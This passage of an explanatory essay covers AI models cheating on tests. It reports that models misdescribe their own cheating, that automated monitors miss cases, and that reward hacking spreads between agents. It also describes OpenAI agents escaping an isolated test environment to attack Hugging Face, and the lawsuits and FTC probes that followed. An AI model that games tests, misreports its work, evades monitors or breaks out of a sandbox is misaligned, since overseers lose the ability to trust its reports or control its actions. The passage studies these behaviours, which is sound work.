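In Vending-Bench, GPT-5.5 paid refunds and quoted real prices, while Opus 4.7 did neither. But here GPT-5.5 cheated at least as often as Opus 4.7, so a model that deals honestly with customers and suppliers may still cheat on a test.

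AISI found that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than less capable ones, and concluded that training methods substantially influence cheating. This is encouraging, because developers choose those methods. Some later results also suggest progress. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings of more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

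The July tests and Gray Swan's used different tasks, rules and models, so the gap between their rates doesn't show that cheating fell from about 10 percent to 1. Gray Swan's results show that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less than their rivals on the same test, but not how much either company has improved since July.

### Deception that developers miss

Developers can select only against the deception they detect. Suppose 10 percent of a model's reports are deceptive, half in ways that tests catch and half in ways that they miss. If training removes 90 percent of the deception that tests catch, the measured rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, but the true rate falls only from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. The true rate might fall even less if training taught the model to replace lies that tests catch with lies that they miss.

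Asking models whether they cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI measured the cheating rates with an automated monitor and warns that they are minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases.

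A low rate can also mean that testers haven't found the situation in which a model misbehaves, as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) warns about its own comparisons. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This removes much of the doubt about whether an agent cheated, but it measures only whether agents take the planted shortcuts.

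Agents can also pick up cheating from one another after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94 percent cheated too, although agents working alone rarely did. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's submission, 34 percent still cheated.

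The cheating also carried over to new problems, where agents had no earlier submissions to copy. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A developer that tests agents one at a time may therefore underestimate how often they will cheat in a team. Companies might reduce copying by removing rejected cheats from the shared record instead of labeling them.

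### Courts and regulators

Legal penalties can make deception and carelessness expensive even when customers don't leave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The court has not yet ruled on this claim.

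The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic says in the article that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. So an investigation can be costly even if the agency finds no violation.

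Such potential costs give developers a reason to pay for prevention. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $200 million in penalties and lost contracts, and better isolation of its agents would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10 percent to 2 percent. The developer should then be willing to spend up to $16 million a year on the improvement.

But legal penalties are likely to discourage break-ins more than flattery, because courts, like developers, can act only on what they learn about. A company whose systems have been attacked has good reason to complain, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. A person who has received flattering bad advice may never know that anything went wrong.

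Penalties could also discourage developers from being honest. If a company looks for misconduct in its models and publishes what it finds, it gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence against it that they would mostly lack if it had never looked. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to run the same tests and by punishing concealment more heavily than the misconduct itself.
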